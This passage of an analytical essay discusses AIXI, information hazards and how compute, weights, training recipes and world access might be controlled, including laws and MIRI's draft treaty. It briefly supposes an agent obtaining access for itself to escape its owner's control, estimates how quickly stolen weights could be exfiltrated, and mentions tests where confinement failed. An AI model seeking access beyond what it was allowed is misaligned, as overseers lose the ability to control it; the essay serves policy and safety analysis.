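One weakness of the argument is that its winning methods were chosen in hindsight. Generality and compute are not enough unless a method also uses its compute well. MC-AIXI-CTW also relies on search and learning and has very little built-in knowledge, but every irrelevant bit in its input can double the experience it needs. Older neural networks were general learners too, but the transformer outperformed them by a growing margin. Some of the winning methods also depend on human insight. Sutton mentions convolution, a network design based on the fact that an object looks much the same wherever it appears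 in a picture.

AIXI is the extreme case of Sutton's advice, since it consists of search and learning with no built-in knowledge of any subject. It shows that unlimited compute can replace everything else, while AIXItl shows how inefficiently limited compute does so. Schmidhuber described programs that evolve better ways of evolving programs in a 1987 thesis, when computing cost about 10⁸ times as much as it does now. That entire price drop would let AIXItl consider programs only 27 bits longer. Cheaper computing has therefore barely helped blind search, though it has transformed methods that use compute efficiently.

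### Idea hazards and data hazards

In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified the ways true information can cause harm. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk even without detailed instructions. The idea of a fission bomb, for example, may be enough for a country with physicists and factories to start a programme. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an idea that is already public but that few people have noticed.

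AIXI's equation would be an idea hazard if a well-prepared developer could work out from it how to build a dangerous system. Such developers have had the equation since 2000, and their direct approximations have handled only small games and a simulated epidemic. Trained weights are clearly a data hazard, because their value lies in billions of exact numbers that nobody could guess. A training recipe can be either kind of hazard, since it may be an idea, such as "train a very large transformer on internet text", or data, such as the settings that make a particular training run succeed.

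The table applies the distinction to five ingredients of a capable agent.

| Ingredient | Who has it | What it does alone | Can others rederive it? | Can anyone withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI's equation | everyone | nothing that a computer can finish | yes, from two older theories | no |
| Training recipe | the public in outline, a few companies in detail | nothing without data and chips | yes, given time and large experiments | for a while |
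| Compute | a few companies and states in bulk, everyone in small amounts | nothing without software | only with advanced chip factories | yes, while few factories exist |
| Trained weights | the developer, or everyone after publication | nothing until someone runs them | only by training again or by imitating the model's outputs | until the first leak or release |
| Loop with access to the world | any programmer for the code, system owners for the access | very little with a weak model | the code in an afternoon | the access, but not the code |

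Anyone who knows Solomonoff's prior and expectimax can combine them to get AIXI's equation. Removing the equation from textbooks would therefore achieve nothing, and the attempt might create an attention hazard by suggesting that the equation is more useful than it is.

Keeping a training recipe secret delays rivals, but probably for less time as computers grow. Forethought argues that many of the best methods gain more on large computers, which makes them easier to notice. If nobody had invented the transformer, researchers would be unlikely to miss it for long now, because even a badly built one would beat the older design by a wide margin. Researchers can also infer from a rival's success that a good recipe exists, which is often the most valuable thing to know.

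Chips are the easiest ingredient to count. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a treaty proposal notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips, that Taiwan's TSMC makes them, and that TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. But chip controls limit only how much compute people have, and better methods keep increasing what people can do with a given amount.

Model weights are easy to copy, even though producing them takes enormous effort. A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each fills two terabytes, which a thief could send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. The developer cannot get the stolen copy back after that. The thief still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

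Access to the world is the only ingredient that an owner can take away from a finished agent at any moment, by revoking a password or unplugging a cable. This works for a company that supervises its own model, but not against someone who runs a copy elsewhere or after an agent has obtained other access for itself.

An attacker can get a dangerous agent without AIXI's equation, either by training a model with a recipe, data and a large amount of compute, or by obtaining the weights of a model that someone else has trained. In both cases, the attacker then needs enough compute to run the model and a loop that connects it to the world.

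### A mathematics system that knows the equation

Suppose a laboratory builds a system that only proves theorems. It was trained on formal proofs, has no internet connection, and returns proofs that a separate program checks. One of its textbooks contains AIXI's equation.

The system could use the equation to prove theorems about AIXI, but not to plan. It has no hardware that could evaluate the equation and no data about people, companies or computer networks from which to learn a world model. Cohen's exception for an agent that has only ever seen chess positions probably applies here, since the system has little evidence that its rewards come from a computer in a room. Deleting the equation would not make the system noticeably safer, and a system capable of original mathematics could easily derive the equation again.

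The system's general ability to design algorithms deserves more concern. Genewein and colleagues list AI systems that have found faster ways to multiply matrices and better circuits for production chips. These are ordinary results in mathematics and engineering, but they can make other models cheaper to train. A theorem prover with no internet access could therefore contribute to a dangerous training recipe if people used its results. A laboratory that wanted to prevent this would have to review the system's results and control which experiments it could run, since what the system had read about AIXI would hardly matter.

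A general language model that a laboratory uses only for mathematics is a different case, because it still contains knowledge of people and networks. Only its instructions and lack of access confine it. The security tests of 2026, in which a set-up error connected Claude models to the internet, show how easily such confinement can fail. An engineering system needs extra care even if its training was narrow, because people or machines will build what it designs.

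### What laws and proposals restrict

Existing laws mostly use training compute as a sign that a model deserves scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. Neither law prohibits training runs of any size or restricts the publication of algorithms.

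Kaplan says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below California's threshold, and that better methods will make the European threshold less effective too.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has revised the rules several times. In January 2025 it issued a rule on exporting the weights of the most compute-intensive closed models, but withdrew it in May before companies had to comply. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights. Companies mostly guard their training recipes themselves, as trade secrets.

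The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has made a much stricter proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Owners would have to move any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, into a monitored facility. A cluster of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

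The treaty would also restrict research on algorithms, which Scher and colleagues call "controversial and normally a bad idea". They give three reasons for the restriction. Steady progress in algorithms would eventually make consumer computers dangerous, and monitoring those computers would be difficult and wrong. A sudden advance like the transformer could undermine the limits on compute without warning. And a type of AI unlike today's neural networks might need so much less compute that the limits would fail.

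MIRI cites nuclear secrecy as a precedent, including the US doctrine that some information about atomic weapons is "born secret", or classified from the moment anyone discovers it. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict training methods that greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose systems or greatly reduce the compute they need. AIXI's equation does neither, so even this treaty would not restrict it. The treaty would restrict a practical method for approximating AIXI on ordinary hardware. The draft permits medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation but restricts work on more efficient AI chips, so a mathematics system that improved chip circuits would fit both a permitted and a restricted category.

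Scher and colleagues think the restrictions are enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They propose interviews, protection for whistleblowers and a list of approved methods for medium-sized training runs. They admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, could expose sensitive information and leaves some room for authoritarian abuse. They also admit that governments are not yet willing to adopt it.

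A rough calculation shows how much the treaty depends on its research restrictions. A cluster of 16 H100s is just small enough to escape monitoring. At about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each chip, it would need 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴, so it is a slow way to break the ban today. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, then in three years the same chips could match today's 10²⁴-operation model with 67 days of training.

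Forethought considers this rate too high for a world that limits compute, because many past improvements helped only as compute grew. It cites a projection by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms would have become only 155 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, rather than 21,400 times, if training compute had been fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. That is a factor of about 1.9 a year. At that rate, after three years the 16 chips would need about nine months instead of 67 days. On these figures, a cap on compute would last longer than Scher and colleagues assume, and the case for restricting research would be weaker. The same evidence counts against plans that slow research but let compute grow, such as *AI 2040*, a proposal that would let training runs reach 10³² operations by 2035.

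None of these estimates applies to the kind of discovery Byrnes expects. He imagines researchers with about ten H100s, fewer than the treaty would monitor. They would finish training in about two months at his figure of 2 × 10²² operations. The treaty would require them to seek approval, but inspectors would have no large cluster to find. Only the research restrictions could stop such a project in advance, and Byrnes thinks governments are very unlikely to control people who publish small experiments online. He recalls that US export restrictions on an algorithm once failed to stop its spread and that a court struck them down.
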